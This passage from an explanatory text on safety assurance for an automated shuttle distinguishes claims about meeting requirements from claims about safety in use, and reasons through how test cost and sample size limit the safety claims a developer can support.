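But the two conclusions can still differ. In the example with parked vans, the detector meets its required rate, but the shuttle exceeds the injury limit. An assessor who checks only whether the detector passed would miss this, whatever they called the test. For the procedure to work, assessors therefore need to agree only on what the developer is comparing with what. They can use different names for the brake test and still agree that it supports a claim about stopping within 13 m. If they cannot agree whether a claim concerns a requirement or safety in use, they should rewrite the claim before choosing a test.

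### Do cost and available tools decide anyway?

Developers' choice of methods is usually limited by their budget, their deadline, the simulator they already know and the time they have on a test track, which may be only a week. Catalogues such as *V&V methods for SCP evaluation of automated systems* (de la Vara and Schlick, 2020) can help them find alternatives, but developers still need people who can use those methods. The methods also differ greatly in cost. Zhao and colleagues judge that formal methods save the most, and that road tests cost more than simulation because of the hardware and staff.

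Developers can reasonably choose between methods on cost when those methods can support the same claim. If the method needed for a stronger claim is too expensive, the developer may have to make a weaker claim, because the expense does not make a cheaper method sufficient to support the stronger one.

Suppose the shuttle's developer can afford only 300 representative tests with people or dummies stepping out, and has no usable data from the detector. If the shuttle passes them all, the developer can claim a success rate of about 99%. With the earlier figures for collisions and injuries, a 1% failure rate would mean up to one severe or fatal injury in 50,000 hours, or one every two and a half years for this fleet. That is 40 times the limit. The cost of running 30,000 tests would not justify making the original claim without them. The developer could lower the speed, fence off part of the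 route, keep an attendant on board or delay the service until it has better evidence.

Choosing methods to suit each claim can also save money. A few days of track tests would measure the shuttle's braking distance better than a million simulated journeys. The developer can spend the savings on recording how people step out from behind parked vans, since a modest error in that data could reverse the conclusion about injuries.
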